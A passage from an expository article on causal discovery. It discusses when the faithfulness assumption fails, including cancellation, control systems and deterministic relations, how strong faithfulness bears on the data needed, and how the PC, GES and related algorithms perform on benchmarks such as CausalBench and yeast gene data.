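| Conditional exponential families that meet regularity conditions, including linear Gaussian and discrete models | faithful models are open and dense, and unfaithful parameters have zero volume |
| Conditional densities that are bounded and cannot change too abruptly | faithful models are open and dense |

The results in the last two rows require the class to contain at least one faithful model. This condition holds for linear Gaussian models, discrete models and real-valued variables with ordinary densities.

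The unrestricted result isn't enough for PC or FCI, because the algorithms also need consistent independence tests, which Boeken and colleagues establish only for the other two classes. The results also allow for hidden variables, as FCI requires, but they don't cover systems with feedback, for which the question is still open.

"Open and dense" is also weaker than "has probability one". The interval from 0 to 1 contains an open and dense set of total length 1/2, which a random point misses half the time. So for the last class in the table, a critic could accept the theorem and still think unfaithful models are common.

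### Balance by coincidence and by design

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that even zero volume doesn't imply rarity. The rational numbers take up zero length on the number line, yet people use them far more often than irrational ones because they don't choose numbers at random. Inferring rarity from zero volume therefore requires a further premise about how causes get their strengths.

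According to *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger, 2017), the philosopher Daniel Steel showed in 2006 that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strength of each causal effect varies continuously, both on its own and when any of the others are fixed.

The best-known example of cancellation, introduced by the philosopher Germund Hesslow in 1976, seems to meet this condition. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. Suppose pregnancy causes 10 extra cases per 10,000 pregnant women, and the pill reduces the yearly chance of pregnancy from 32% to 2%. For every 10,000 women who take it, the pill then prevents three cases a year. If it also directly causes exactly three, women who take it and women who don't will have the same rate of thrombosis.

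However, no mechanism keeps the pill's direct effect at three cases. A different dose might cause four. Among women who would have only a 12% chance of pregnancy without the pill, the pill prevents one case instead of three, so the effects no longer cancel. Hesslow's example shows that exact cancellation is possible but gives no reason to expect it.

Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover argue that we should expect causes to cancel out when somebody wants them to. In Steel's version of their objection, a city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster and would cause more deaths, so the city hires just enough police to keep deaths at their old level. The strengths of these causes don't vary independently, because the city chooses one to offset the others.

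Steel replied that such a policy guarantees cancellation only if the city can push the strengths towards their target and nothing else randomly pushes them away. This is a good reply to the claim that the balance will be exact, since no city controls its death rate that precisely. It is less reassuring about approximate balance, which can persist despite some random variation.

Weinberger argues instead that the strength of a cause is a fixed number within any one population, so it can have a probability only if it depends on something that varies across populations, such as the number of police. For the effects to cancel exactly, the city must also respond to whatever determines how deadly speeding is. That factor affects both the amount of speeding, through the police, and the number of deaths, so it is a common cause, which causal sufficiency already requires the researcher to measure.

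Once the data include the city's decision, faithfulness fails only if every possible decision makes the effects cancel exactly. Suppose half of all cities hire the extra police and the other half do nothing, and each improvement causes 10 more deaths in the cities that do nothing. Across all the cities, an improvement causes five more deaths on average, so the link is visible. But a researcher whose data come only from cities that hired the police will still miss it.

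The remaining case is cancellation by coincidence. Weinberger argues that a model with a missing arrow explains an independence better than a model whose strengths just happen to balance, and that it predicts the independence from the graph alone, without needing particular numbers. He doesn't claim that coincidental cancellation is improbable, since coincidences can be likely: two uncoordinated coins that each land heads 90% of the time will probably both land heads. Cartwright had already asked why a theory that gets its predictions from the graph alone should be more likely to be true than one that also uses the numbers. Weinberger's argument doesn't show why, but it gives a reason to try the faithful model first. He accepts that this is little help in a field where cancellation is known to be common.

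### Balance by evolution

Andersen thinks biology is such a field. Animals that fail to keep their internal state steady tend to die, so survivors are disproportionately those whose opposing mechanisms balance. Running, for example, heats the body but also causes sweating, which cools it.

Andersen's main example is sea slugs in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. These animals can seal off their outer tissue, and their muscle cells have two pumps that move ions in and out. She argues that salinity inside the animal is therefore independent of salinity outside it, despite several causal links between them. This independence would hold across the animals' whole normal range of conditions, not just at one value by chance.

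The example is better evidence for approximate balance than for exact independence. The biologists Andersen quotes report that sodium and potassium concentrations in the cells both fall when the water is less salty and rise when it is saltier. The pumps seem to protect the balance between the ions, but the concentrations still depend on how salty the water outside is.

Weinberger replies that evolved balance is a form of selection bias. Survival is a common effect of the heating and cooling mechanisms, and biologists study only survivors. In a population that also included the animals that died, the two mechanisms would not be coordinated, and running would be correlated with body temperature.

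This explains where the balance comes from, but it doesn't help a biologist who can study only living animals. FCI allows for selection bias, but its proof assumes faithfulness within the selected population, and that assumption would fail here because running and temperature would be independent in that population. Weinberger grants that such cases may show that selection bias is more common than people thought.

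### A thermostat

Control systems raise a harder problem, because they can hide a cause without any precise balance of strengths. Consider a thermostat, and measure everything in degrees from the temperature it is set to. The room's temperature is the push from the weather plus the push from the heating. Every minute, the thermostat increases the heating by half of the remaining shortfall. A cold front then arrives that would cool an unheated room by four degrees:

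| Minutes after the cold front | Weather | Heating | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −4 | 3.996 | −0.004 |

If the weather stays the same for an hour, the room will be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ degrees too cold. If the thermostat corrects 30% of the shortfall each minute instead of half, the room will be about two billionths of a degree too cold. Nobody has to choose the percentage precisely, since any correction above zero and below 200% eventually brings the room back to the set temperature.

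The argument from zero volume technically applies even here. If the thermostat corrects a fraction k of the shortfall each minute, the share of the weather's effect that remains after an hour is (1 − k)⁶⁰, which is zero only if k = 1. Almost every such thermostat is therefore faithful, but the remaining effect is too small for any thermometer to detect.

Suppose that a researcher takes one reading after each long spell of steady weather. Small draughts make the room's temperature vary slightly, but this variation is unrelated to the weather or the heating. The heating is almost perfectly correlated with the weather. PC links those two and leaves the room's temperature unconnected to either, although both affect it. The graph therefore wrongly implies that turning off the heating during the cold front would not affect the room's temperature, when it would soon lower it by four degrees.

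Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated the same kind of controller in continuous time. A disturbance D and the controller's output O add up to the controlled variable P, and O changes at a rate proportional to P's distance from its target. Over 1,000 seconds, the correlations were:

- O and D, which have no direct link from D to O: −0.999
- O and P, which affect each other directly: 0.002
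- D and P, where D affects P directly: 0.043

The correlation between O and P is near zero because P is proportional to the rate at which O changes. Over a long period, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its rate of change, since it passes through each level as often on the way up as on the way down. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage varies randomly and a researcher samples it too slowly, even a test that can detect more than correlation will show almost no connection between the two.

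The correlation between D and P is small but not zero. Because O and P are uncorrelated, it equals the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. The controller made P's standard deviation 23.2 times smaller than D's, so the correlation is 0.043. Kennaway treats this value as zero because unrelated series of this kind often show correlations that large by chance in a single run. But the value barely changed from run to run, so a long enough record would distinguish it from zero. His claim that more data can't help is right about O and P, but not about D and P.

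The philosopher Worth Boone replies that these systems violate the assumption of no feedback, rather than faithfulness. PC assumes an acyclic graph, so Kennaway's example is outside its stated scope. But Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, shows that treating each variable at each moment as a separate variable removes the cycle. The weather now affects the room's temperature now, which affects the heating a minute later, and so on. In this larger graph, a brief disturbance is still connected to the temperature much later, but the two are effectively independent.

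Weinberger considers such failures widespread but mostly harmless, as long as the graph describes the system at the right time scale. Readings taken every minute would show the room cooling and the heating responding. Over hours, the weather makes no practical difference to the room's temperature, so a graph without an arrow from one to the other gives the right prediction. This defence works for interventions that leave the thermostat running, but not for turning off the heating, which changes the system that produced the independence.

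Many regulators are also less effective than Kennaway's. The Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine, compensates for brief changes in the engine's load, but Weinberger notes that a lasting change alters the speed. Slow measurements would then still show a connection between load and speed.

### Failures that need no opposing paths

Faithfulness can also fail when one variable exactly determines another. Suppose air pressure affects both wind and rain, and a perfect barometer records the pressure. Wind is independent of pressure given the barometer reading, because the reading determines the pressure exactly, and wind is independent of the reading given the pressure. PC therefore removes the edges linking wind to pressure and to the barometer, and it removes rain's edges for the same reason. The resulting graph links only pressure and the barometer, even though wind and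 rain are correlated.

An exact copy also has zero volume among all possible relationships, but researchers often create such variables. Body mass index, for example, is calculated from height and weight. This kind of failure is usually easy to notice and fix. The researcher can drop the redundant variable or use an extended version of d-separation that Geiger, Verma and Pearl developed for known deterministic relations.

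A variable that never changes is harder to deal with. Fires need oxygen, but data from houses with the same oxygen level can't show this. The only remedy is to find data in which the level varies.

Exclusive-or relations, such as a bell that rings when two coins match, hide causes in another way. The bell is exactly independent of each coin only if the coins are exactly fair. If each lands heads 51% of the time, the bell depends weakly on the first coin, ringing 51% of the time when it shows heads and 49% when it shows tails. Exact fairness is improbable in nature but normal in experiments. Suppose doctors use fair coins to assign two drugs, and 60% of patients recover if they get exactly one drug, but only 40% if they get both or neither. Each drug on its own then appears to make no difference, because half the patients recover with or without it, but comparing all four groups reveals the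 effect.

*When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophical manuscript on nonlinear systems, adds the case of causes whose effects change direction over time. In its example, predators reduce the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecological cycle and increase it in the other. If the phases last equally long and the effects are equally strong, the overall correlation is zero.

The manuscript argues that this requires no fine-tuning, but the phases must be roughly balanced. If the correlation is 0.6 in one phase and −0.6 in the other, and the first lasts 70% of the time, the overall correlation is 0.24, which is easy to detect. Even when the phases are equal, the variables may still be dependent. In a simple linear version, prey growth varies more when the number of predators is far from average, so a test for more than correlation could detect the link. Recording the phase would make the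 link obvious. The manuscript grants that exact independence is rare in such systems and bases its case on dependences too weak to detect.

### Evidence that would settle it

How often causes cancel is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields. One way to investigate it is to repeat a study under different conditions, as Pearl suggests. This should break a coincidental balance like the one in Hesslow's example. If the independence persists, either there is no causal link or something is maintaining the balance.

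An experiment can help distinguish these possibilities. If somebody turns on a portable heater and the room's temperature doesn't change, but the central heating's output drops, a thermostat is probably compensating for the heater. Kennaway notes that in such systems the lack of a response can be evidence of a causal connection. Researchers can also disable the suspected regulator, push the system beyond the range the regulator can handle, or take measurements faster than it can respond. Andersen points out that if a process recovers within 50 milliseconds, readings taken every 500 milliseconds will miss the recovery.

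She objects to relying on these tests because researchers must know which variable to disturb, how far and on what time scale, which is the kind of causal knowledge they lack at the start. That is a serious problem for a single unfamiliar system, but less so for a whole field. Geneticists, for example, could take links that experiments have established and count how many are undetectable in observational data at their normal sampling rate. If a tenth of the links were undetectable even in very large samples, PC would probably miss about a tenth of the field's other links too. The experimenters would have to have chosen their pairs of genes without first looking for correlations, or the count would leave out the links that cancellation hides. Neither Andersen nor Weinberger offers such a count.

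## How much data does a right answer need?

Causes may nearly cancel even if they never cancel exactly, and a finite sample can't distinguish a very weak dependence from none. PC may need only a few thousand observations if the weakest dependence it relies on is a partial correlation of 0.1, but tens of millions if it is 0.001. The amount of data PC needs therefore depends on how close real systems come to violating faithfulness.

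### Strong faithfulness

The impossibility theorem of Robins and colleagues relies on distributions that are faithful but arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), exclude these distributions by setting a minimum strength for dependences. A Gaussian distribution is *λ-strong-faithful* to a causal graph if, for every two variables X and Y and every set S of other variables, either S d-separates X from Y or

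|ρ(X, Y | S)| > λ

Here ρ is the partial correlation and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness.

Under this assumption, every partial correlation is either exactly zero or larger than λ in absolute value. We can therefore choose a sample size that separates the two cases without knowing anything else about the distribution. Suppose we treat X and Y as dependent when the estimated partial correlation is above λ/2. The standard error of the estimate is about 1/√n, so with n = 43/λ² observations, each test is wrong at most about one time in a thousand. As before, this keeps PC's chance of error with four variables to at most about 2.4%. The required sample sizes are:

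- 4,300 observations if λ = 0.1
- 430,000 if λ = 0.01
- 43 million if λ = 0.001

Each of these works for every distribution that meets the assumption, as uniform consistency requires. Zhang and Spirtes prove in general that, for any fixed λ above zero, the usual algorithms are uniformly consistent without modification. This includes FCI, because the proof doesn't assume causal sufficiency. Valid confidence intervals also become possible for any effect that the equivalence class determines.

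A researcher can also fix the sample size and solve for λ. With 1,000 observations of four variables, λ must be at least 0.2 to give the same error rate. A larger sample lets her make a weaker assumption. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, report that λ can shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, if the number of variables stays fixed. With many variables there are more chances for error, so λ has to be larger. Kalisch and Bühlmann's proof for large sparse graphs requires λ to be around √(d · log p / n), where p is the number of variables and d is the largest number of neighbours any of them has. For 100 variables with at most three neighbours each and 1,000 observations, that is about 0.12, ignoring constants.

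Zhang and Spirtes defend the assumption by extending the zero-volume argument for faithfulness. For any graph and any smooth prior over its parameters, we can make the probability of a violation as small as we like by choosing a small enough λ. But a smaller λ requires more data, so we also need to know how small λ must be. Some graphs rule out a large λ. If a variable has 100 independent causes, the squares of its correlations with them add up to at most 1, so at least one correlation is no larger than 0.1 in absolute value.

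### Three variables and six surfaces

Uhler and colleagues worked out how much of the parameter space a given λ excludes. In their simplest example, X1 affects X2 with strength a and X3 with strength b, X2 affects X3 with strength c, and every noise term has variance 1. Every pair has a direct link, so the graph entails no independences. The parameters can still produce six:

| Variables | Conditioning on | Independent when |
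|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | nothing | a = 0 |
| X1 and X3 | nothing | b + ac = 0 |
| X2 and X3 | nothing | c + ab + a²c = 0 |
| X1 and X2 | X3 | a = bc |
| X1 and X3 | X2 | b = 0 |
| X2 and X3 | X1 | c = 0 |

The earlier example of studying, confidence and exam marks had a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, which satisfies the fourth equation.

If each strength lies between −1 and 1, the possible models form a cube. Each of the six equations describes a surface inside it, three of them flat and three curved. The surfaces themselves have no volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes the points near them, which fill part of the cube. The region around each surface takes up a fraction of the cube close to λ or somewhat larger. With λ = 0.01, the six regions together make up about 6% of the cube.

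A researcher who knew that the variables occurred in the order X1, X2, X3 would need only the three tests of a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0. She could still miss a weak arrow, but strong effects could not combine to hide an arrow.

### Larger and denser graphs

The number of surfaces grows with the number of variables, and it grows much faster if the graph has many loops (ignoring the direction of the arrows). Uhler and colleagues prove that the share of models that violate strong faithfulness is at least

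1 − (1 − λ)^m

where m depends on the type of graph. For a tree with p variables, in which all arrows lead away from one root, m is p − 1. For a single loop, it is p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2. The third type has one variable that affects p − 2 others, all of which affect the last variable, and there m is (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1). With ten variables, the minimum shares are:

| Graph | m | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
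|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single loop | 46 | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| Eight parallel paths | 1,032 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

They also simulated random graphs, drawing each strength uniformly between −1 and 1. In graphs of ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, nearly all the models violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1, about 90% did at λ = 0.01, and about 70% did at λ = 0.001. Violations were more common in larger and denser graphs. Even with tens of millions of observations, the uniform guarantee would therefore not cover most of these models.

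These shares somewhat overstate PC's difficulties, because strong faithfulness covers dependences that PC does not need to detect. In a chain of ten variables where each affects the next with strength 0.5, the first and last have a correlation of about 0.002, but PC can miss it without harm because the two have no direct link. Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations, counting only dependences between directly linked variables, conditional on sets of variables no larger than the largest number of neighbours any variable has. Even conservative PC needs to detect nearly all of these dependences. The share of violations fell only slightly, and mostly in sparse graphs.

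Weak arrows account for only some of the violations. When Uhler and colleagues required every arrow's strength to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value, the share of violations fell sharply for trees and less for single loops, but hardly changed for graphs with many parallel paths. This is the most serious result for PC's users because it means PC can miss large effects as well as the negligible ones they may not mind missing.

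The same bounds limit how many variables PC can handle. Strong faithfulness becomes typical as the sample size n grows only if the number of variables grows more slowly than √(n / log n) in trees with few neighbours per variable, or more slowly than log n in graphs with many parallel paths. Kalisch and Bühlmann's proof allows many more variables, but it assumes a form of strong faithfulness. Uhler and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic in such cases, unless the strengths of real effects are far from uniform.

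### Nonlinear models

The problem extends beyond PC and other correlation-based methods. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) studied nonlinear models in which small, randomly initialised neural networks determined how each variable depended on its causes. They measured dependence with partial correlations between ranks instead of values. Finite datasets rarely have a clean gap between zero and nonzero correlations, so the researchers estimated λ as the threshold that best separated the d-separated pairs from the rest. With six variables and an average of one neighbour each, about half of the distributions passed at λ = 0.03 and a fifth at λ = 0.1.

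They then generated 90 datasets from graphs with five variables and about five arrows each, and tried to recover the graphs' equivalence classes. Their method was too slow for practical use, but it removed most sources of error other than limited data. They trained a separate network for each variable and each possible set of its direct causes, using the same kind of network that had generated the data. They scored every possible graph, so the search could not miss the best-scoring one.

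| Observations | Equivalence classes recovered, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

The datasets that took 8,000 observations all had an estimated λ below 0.05, while those that took only 20 had values around 0.2.

More than tripling the sample from 2,500 produced only one more success. The extra data helped in a separate test on ten models, where the average number of graphs that scored significantly better than the true class fell from 7.1 to 1.3. But the method returns the wrong answer if even one graph scores better than the true class.

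The recovery counts are stronger evidence than the estimates of λ, because rank correlations measure dependence imperfectly in nonlinear models. A strong U-shaped effect can produce a rank correlation of zero. Adjusting for the ranks of a common cause may also leave some correlation between its effects, even though those effects are independent given the cause.

### Are real systems like random ones?

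The results of both studies depend on how they drew their random models. *Causal Inference* points out that sampling "uniformly" has no definite meaning until we choose a set of parameters. Suppose X affects Y with strength a, and both noise terms have variance 1. If we draw a uniformly between −1 and 1, the correlation is below 0.1 in absolute value about 10% of the time. If we instead draw the share of Y's variance that X explains uniformly between 0 and 1/2, which covers the same range of models, this happens 2% of the time. Uhler and colleagues note that they would have found more violations if the strengths had been concentrated near zero, and fewer if they had been concentrated near −1 and 1.

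Real systems could be better or worse than these random ones. Researchers usually measure variables that they expect to matter, so very weak arrows should be rarer. But Mazaheri and colleagues argue that cancellation may be unlikely in a randomly selected model but very likely in practice, because engineering and evolution produce control systems. The city with the extra police could achieve at most approximate balance, but that is enough to violate strong faithfulness.

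So the 70% and 90% figures are not estimates of how often PC fails in genetics or economics. But the reason the shares grow applies there too. A larger graph has more dependences that must exceed λ, and when there are many parallel paths, strong arrows don't ensure that they will. Olko and colleagues think it highly improbable that large real systems satisfy strong faithfulness, but they also call for tests on real data, which may behave differently from randomly initialised networks.

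### Allowing weak arrows

Strong faithfulness excludes two quite different things: near-cancellation and weak arrows. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, keep only part of the first restriction and drop the second. Their assumption is a stricter version of triangle-faithfulness, which says that cancellation never hides a link within a triangle. Let e be the strength of the arrow between X and Z when all variables have variance 1, and let k be a fixed positive number. Wherever triangle-faithfulness requires X and Z to be dependent given a set W, *k-triangle-faithfulness* requires that

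|ρ(X, Z | W)| ≥ k·|e|

The minimum partial correlation is now proportional to the strength of the arrow, so an arrow can be as weak as we like. The assumption excludes only arrows whose partial correlation is much smaller than their strength. In the exam example, if studying raises confidence with strength 0.41 instead of 0.4, the cancellation is no longer exact, and the partial correlation between studying and confidence, given the mark, is 0.0067. When the variables are rescaled to variance 1, the arrow's strength is 0.38, about 57 times as large. The assumption excludes this model if k is 0.05, but not if k is 0.01.

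Spirtes and Zhang count a false link or a false arrowhead as an error, but not a missing link. They don't try to recover the whole equivalence class, which they think would require something like strong faithfulness. Their algorithm is a version of conservative PC that tests every possible conditioning set. Before classifying Y as a collider or non-collider between X and Z, it also tests whether the partial correlations with and without Y differ by at least a chosen amount L. A larger L reduces errors but leaves more cases undecided. They prove that the algorithm's highest chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. A second algorithm estimates the strengths of some arrows with the same kind of guarantee and returns "Unknown" for the rest.

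The proofs assume a fixed number of variables, linear Gaussian relationships and no hidden common causes. The algorithms also need more computation than PC and condition on larger sets, which makes some of their tests less powerful. Spirtes and Zhang call their work a first step, and say it isn't clear that the new assumption is substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness. The new assumption clearly helps a researcher who cares only about large effects, because tiny ones no longer invalidate the guarantee. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the approach to non-Gaussian models, and *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) covers nonlinear relationships and feedback.

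### No test works for every distribution

Testing conditional independence is much harder without a model such as the Gaussian one. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) considered tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. They proved that if a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a density, then it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however large the sample.

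For example, let X be whether a patient takes a drug, Y whether she recovers, and Z her temperature, recorded to unlimited precision. Suppose the drug helps at every temperature, so X and Y are dependent given Z. Now change the tenth decimal place of each temperature so that it is even for patients who took the drug and odd for the others. We can now tell from the exact temperature who took the drug, so recovery provides no further information about it, and X and Y are independent given Z. But the data look almost the same as before, so a test that detected the original dependence will usually wrongly report one here too. We could design a test that checks the tenth decimal place, but there are endless other ways to hide the same information.

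This problem is separate from near-cancellation. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions are not close to any conditionally independent one, and that no test with a guaranteed false-positive rate can detect the dependence even in those. Assuming a minimum strength for dependences therefore doesn't help, and we have to restrict which conditionally independent distributions are possible.

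The problem doesn't arise for unconditional independence, because we can shuffle the values of Y and see whether the original data show a stronger association than the shuffled data. It also doesn't arise if Z takes only a few values, since we can run a separate test for each value. For continuous Z, assuming that its effects are fairly smooth is usually reasonable, and this rules out codes in the tenth decimal place. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then testing whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. This controls false positives if the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the true averages of X and Y given Z shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. But it can miss a dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated.

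They conclude that choosing a suitable test requires some domain knowledge. This partly supports the sceptics' claim that causal inference needs background knowledge, though knowing that an effect is smooth is much less demanding than knowing which variables cause which.

Even if every test is valid, that doesn't tell us how reliable the whole graph is. Averin and colleagues point out that the power of the individual tests alone isn't enough to calculate the probability of recovering the right graph, because PC uses the result of one test to decide what to do next. Adding up the tests' error rates gives an upper limit on the probability of any error, but calculating it requires knowing λ or something like it.

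### Pointwise consistency is cheap

Without strong faithfulness or a substitute, most methods can offer only pointwise consistency. Kugler and colleagues argue that this guarantee is too easy to obtain to be a useful standard. Any method that produces a graph can be combined with GES by running both on the same data and returning whichever graph has the better BIC score. With enough data, GES finds the true equivalence class, and no graph outside that class scores as well. The combined method is therefore pointwise consistent under the same assumptions as GES, even if the other method picks graphs at random.

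They also think that the demand for consistency proofs has held back algorithm design. For example, XGES, a successor to GES, keeps GES's sequence of adding and then deleting edges so that the old proof still applies. Newer programs such as BOSS and FLOP search more broadly, and Kugler and colleagues report that these programs perform substantially better than GES. Their developers could still get the consistency guarantee by running GES alongside them.

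There is no such shortcut to uniform consistency, because near an unfaithful distribution the wrong graph gets the better score. In the exam example with strength 0.41, the graph without the arrow from studying to confidence usually has the better BIC score until the sample exceeds about 250,000. With 10,000 observations, GES, an exhaustive search and any other method that picks the better-scoring graph would usually lead to the conclusion that the exam mark causes studying, confidence or both.

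## How the methods fare where the causes are known

A direct way to measure how much near-cancellation and weak assumptions matter in practice is to run the algorithms on a system whose causes we know and count their mistakes. We know the causes of few real systems, so most tests use simulated data or use experimental results in place of the true graph.

### Proteins in a cell and fans in a tunnel

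In 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues measured 11 proteins and lipids in thousands of individual human immune cells, some of which they had treated with chemicals that activate or block particular molecules. Biologists already knew many of the causal links among these molecules, so the data became a standard test for causal discovery.

The reference graph is less reliable than its popularity suggests. Sachs and colleagues inferred a graph with 17 arrows from the data and compared it with the literature, which also supported three arrows that their graph lacked. Some later studies treat the 17-arrow graph as the truth, and others use a version with 20. Studies that use the 17-arrow graph are checking one program's output against another's on the same data. Neither version contains feedback, although signalling pathways often do. With so few arrows, the choice of version could also change which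 method looks best, since a method that returned no arrows would make 17 errors under one and 20 under the other.

In 2025, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two computer-controlled devices, called "causal chambers", whose causes they could check. In one, fans push air through a tunnel fitted with pressure sensors. In the other, light passes through polarising filters to light sensors. The builders know the physics and can confirm an arrow in the reference graph by changing one setting and watching the sensors. If a program's graph disagrees with the reference graph, the error is therefore unlikely to be in the reference graph. But an air tunnel may have little in common with a cell or an economy.

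### Switching genes off

The largest tests come from genetics, where researchers can reduce the activity of hundreds of genes, one at a time, and measure how strongly each cell expresses the others. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two such data sets, one from leukaemia cells and one from retinal cells, each with more than 160,000 cells. The experimenters had reduced the activity of 622 genes in the first and 383 in the second. About 11,000 cells in each set were untreated, and PC used only untreated cells.

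Nobody knows the true graph here, so Chevalley and colleagues used two substitutes. The first is a pool of databases that list known or suspected interactions. These databases are incomplete, and they don't give directions, so they can't show whether an arrow points the right way. The second is the knock-down data. If a graph contains A → B, knocking down A should change B. Chevalley and colleagues measured the distance between B's distribution in cells where A was knocked down and its distribution in untreated cells, then averaged this distance over all the arrows in the graph.

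| Method | Links in the databases, leukaemia | Links in the databases, retinal | Average change, leukaemia | Average change, retinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 46% | 30% | 0.152 | 0.164 |
| GES | 59% | 38% | 0.164 | 0.151 |
| Sorting by variance | 63% | 34% | 0.171 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 random links | 26% | 14% | – | – |

PC's links were much better than random ones, but on all four measures it did worse than a deliberately crude baseline that orders the genes by variance and regresses each gene on those before it. PC also found about 2% of the links in the databases, compared with 7% to 9% for the baseline.

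This was not quite a fair test of PC, which could not process all the genes in the time available. Chevalley and colleagues therefore split the genes into blocks of 30 and ran PC on each block separately. A gene outside a block that affects two genes inside it is then a hidden common cause, which violates causal sufficiency. PC also could not find links between genes in different blocks, and with 622 genes, each gene shared a block with fewer than 5% of the others. The same problems applied to GES.

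For most methods that used only untreated cells, a larger sample made no clear difference to the average change, and for some it made the results slightly worse. More cells should have helped if sampling error were the main problem, so violated assumptions are a more likely explanation. The blocks are one possible source of violations, but there are others. Genes regulate each other in feedback loops, many recorded values are zero, and cells at different stages of their cycle differ in many genes at once, which makes the stage a hidden common cause.

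Chevalley and colleagues also found that methods that used the knock-downs did no better than those that ignored them. That changed when they opened the problem to competitors. Chevalley et al. (2025) report in *The CausalBench Challenge* that the winning entries clearly improved on the earlier baselines. One of the top performers, now known as Mean Difference, just compares each gene's average expression with and without a given knock-down.

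In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested Mean Difference and five other methods on simulated and real cells. None of the six relies on independence tests, so the results don't apply directly to PC, but they help explain why good results on simulated data don't carry over to real data. In clean simulations with ten genes, the best causal methods were AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated data, and DCDI, which fits a causal model by continuous optimisation. They scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while Mean Difference scored 0.80. When Sprengel and Velten added the kind of measurement noise that real gene sequencing produces, AVICI and DCDI became much less accurate. Mean Difference hardly changed, and with 40 genes it outperformed both.

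On real melanoma cells, Mean Difference again had the highest scores, and several of the causal methods were close to random. Part of Mean Difference's lead comes from the scoring, which rewards a graph for linking each gene to whatever changes when that gene is knocked down. Mean Difference computes almost exactly that, including indirect effects that a causal graph should leave out. It is more informative to compare the methods' graphs with each other, which requires no reference graph. Sprengel and Velten ran the methods that could handle all 221 genes, and no two of the resulting graphs shared more than 4.8% of their combined links. Two nearly correct graphs would have to resemble each other, so at most one of these could be nearly correct.

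### Reordering the variables

PC can also disagree with itself. Colombo and Maathuis, in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, ran it on the expression of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 normal organisms. They repeated the analysis with the genes listed in 25 random orders, which should make no difference. Each run produced a skeleton of about 5,000 edges:

- about 1,500 appeared under every ordering
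- about 1,500 more appeared under at least half of the orderings
- about 2,000 appeared under half of them or fewer

The order of the variables would not affect PC's output if it had a conditional independence oracle. When PC tests for independence using data, it sometimes removes an edge by mistake. It draws its conditioning sets from each variable's current neighbours, so every removal affects which tests it runs afterwards, and a different order leads to different tests. The order can also affect which separating set PC records for a pair, and therefore where it finds colliders.

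PC can make many mistakes on this data set, which has 14.4 million pairs of genes. At the 1% significance level that Colombo and Maathuis used, the first round of tests would find about 144,000 pairs dependent even if every pair were independent. With 63 organisms, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be significant, so PC would also miss many real links.

The instability also affects conclusions about causes. Colombo and Maathuis used each run to rank pairs of genes by the predicted effect of one on the other, and compared the rankings with the results of 234 single-gene knockouts. An earlier published ranking, based on the original gene order, had been significantly better than chance. Some of the 25 new orders gave much better rankings than that one, while others did no better than random guessing.

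A simple fix for the skeleton is to keep every variable's list of neighbours unchanged during each round of tests and update the lists only when the round ends. Colombo and Maathuis made similar changes to the later steps, and found that the modified algorithms performed better with many variables and about as well with few. But an edge that appears under every ordering can still be false. All 25 runs used the same 63 organisms, so if two unrelated genes happened to be strongly correlated in those organisms, PC could link them every time.

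### Breaking one assumption at a time

In real data, several assumptions probably fail at once, and we can't tell which failure caused which error, but simulations can separate them. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) tested 12 methods on data that violated eight assumptions, one at a time. Their main results are for graphs with ten variables and about 20 arrows, with 2,000 observations per data set. They counted the arrows they would have to add, delete or reverse to correct each graph. A method that returned no arrows would therefore make about 20 errors, and random graphs had 26 to 28.

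The table gives the average number of errors for PC, the variance-sorting baseline, and NOTEARS, which fits a linear model by continuous optimisation with a constraint that rules out cycles. All the relationships are linear except in the row for nonlinear effects.

| Violation | PC | NOTEARS | Sorting by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.5 | 11.2 |
| Effects cancel exactly | 13.9 | 2.7 | 12.4 |
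| Nonlinear effects | 17.1 | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| Hidden common causes | 18.1 | 8.5 | 17.6 |
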